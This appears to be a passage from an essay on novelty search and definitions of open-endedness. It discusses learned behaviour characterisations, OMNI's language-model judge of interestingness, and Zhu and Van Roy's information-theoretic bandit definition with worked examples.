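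The experimenter also has to save the best solution when it appears, because, as Gomes and colleagues point out, it may not be in the last generation. They scored every candidate for fitness, even though novelty search never used the score. A species has no experimenter to save its most capable members, so competence lasts in nature only if something in the process itself preserves it, such as the need to survive and reproduce.

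Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, propose learning the description instead of choosing it by hand, because hand-designed features are limited by what people know. Designers still influence the description through the material from which the program learns. For example, if a program learned what to record from robots that had solved earlier mazes, success in those mazes would help determine what counted as different in the next one. The objective would then influence the search again, but only through what had been useful before.

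OMNI, a system for choosing what an agent should learn next, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Because the model learned from human writing about what people find worth doing, it could reject the thousandth robot that stops a few centimetres from the last one, which a novelty score on an open plane cannot do. The model's role is much like that of Picbreeder's visitors.

Judging how interesting something is goes beyond describing how it differs, because it ranks some new things above others. Such a judgement is still weaker than a goal, since a judge can find a tower, a song and a proof interesting without wanting the search to end at any one of them. OMNI therefore adds a standard of worth that novelty search was meant to do without, though it doesn't restore a fixed objective.

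### New to whom?

Formal definitions of open-endedness make this standard explicit. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, describe a 2024 definition by Hughes and colleagues that requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if the observer is more uncertain about future ones than present ones, and learnable if seeing the present ones helps the observer predict future ones.

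A science might stay both new and learnable for a student, since each discovery helps her follow later ones, which still surprise her. Television static is unpredictable but can't be learned, and a clock is easy to learn but soon offers nothing new.

Under this definition, novelty only has meaning relative to an observer. An observer who records exactly where each robot stops on an open plane may keep finding something new, while one who looks only at what the robots can do will soon see the same skill repeated. Novelty search has no separate observer, but the behaviour characterisation plays a similar role by determining which differences count. The definition makes this choice explicit but doesn't specify who should make it.

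Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring anything that improves its performance. They therefore define open-endedness by how much useful information an agent needs. Their definition covers bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, without knowing beforehand how good each action is. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of expected reward ρ is

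B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) measures how much information the action reflects about those facts.

Suppose one of eight boxes contains a prize worth 1. An agent that knows nothing can pick at random and expect 1/8, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To expect the full prize, it must always pick the right box, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. No outcome in this world can require more than 3 bits, however long the agent plays.

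By this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can reach rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the time so far, keeps growing in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy prove that no problem with a finite number of actions is open-ended. Having infinitely many actions is not enough either, because if there are infinitely many boxes with unrelated average rewards, the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

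Their example of an environment that does qualify resembles an endless row of switches. The agent can turn on any finite number of them at once, and its reward is the sum of their values plus some noise. Each value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on. Turning on an unknown switch loses 1 on average. To increase its reward, the agent has to keep learning which switches are good, and there are always more to learn about.

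An agent could also produce endless novelty here by trying a different combination of switches every time. Most combinations would lose points, and the agent's variety would not count as open-ended learning unless it used the results to choose better ones. Zhu and Van Roy thus rule out the useless novelty of the open plane by putting a scalar reward into the definition. Someone who thinks living things adapt without maximising a reward could reasonably object that this assumes the answer. They would still need another way to tell useful variety from useless variety, and the swarm experiments suggest that the search cannot provide one alone.

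The observer-based definition also affects control, because if a system keeps surprising its observer, nobody can inspect all of its products in advance. The designer has to constrain the process instead, for example with a minimal criterion or by giving fitness some weight. Another option is to keep a person involved. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combines human selection with both novelty search and search for an objective. The person can then notice a promising result that no one thought to specify, although she can't always recognise its promise, as the skull's ancestors show.
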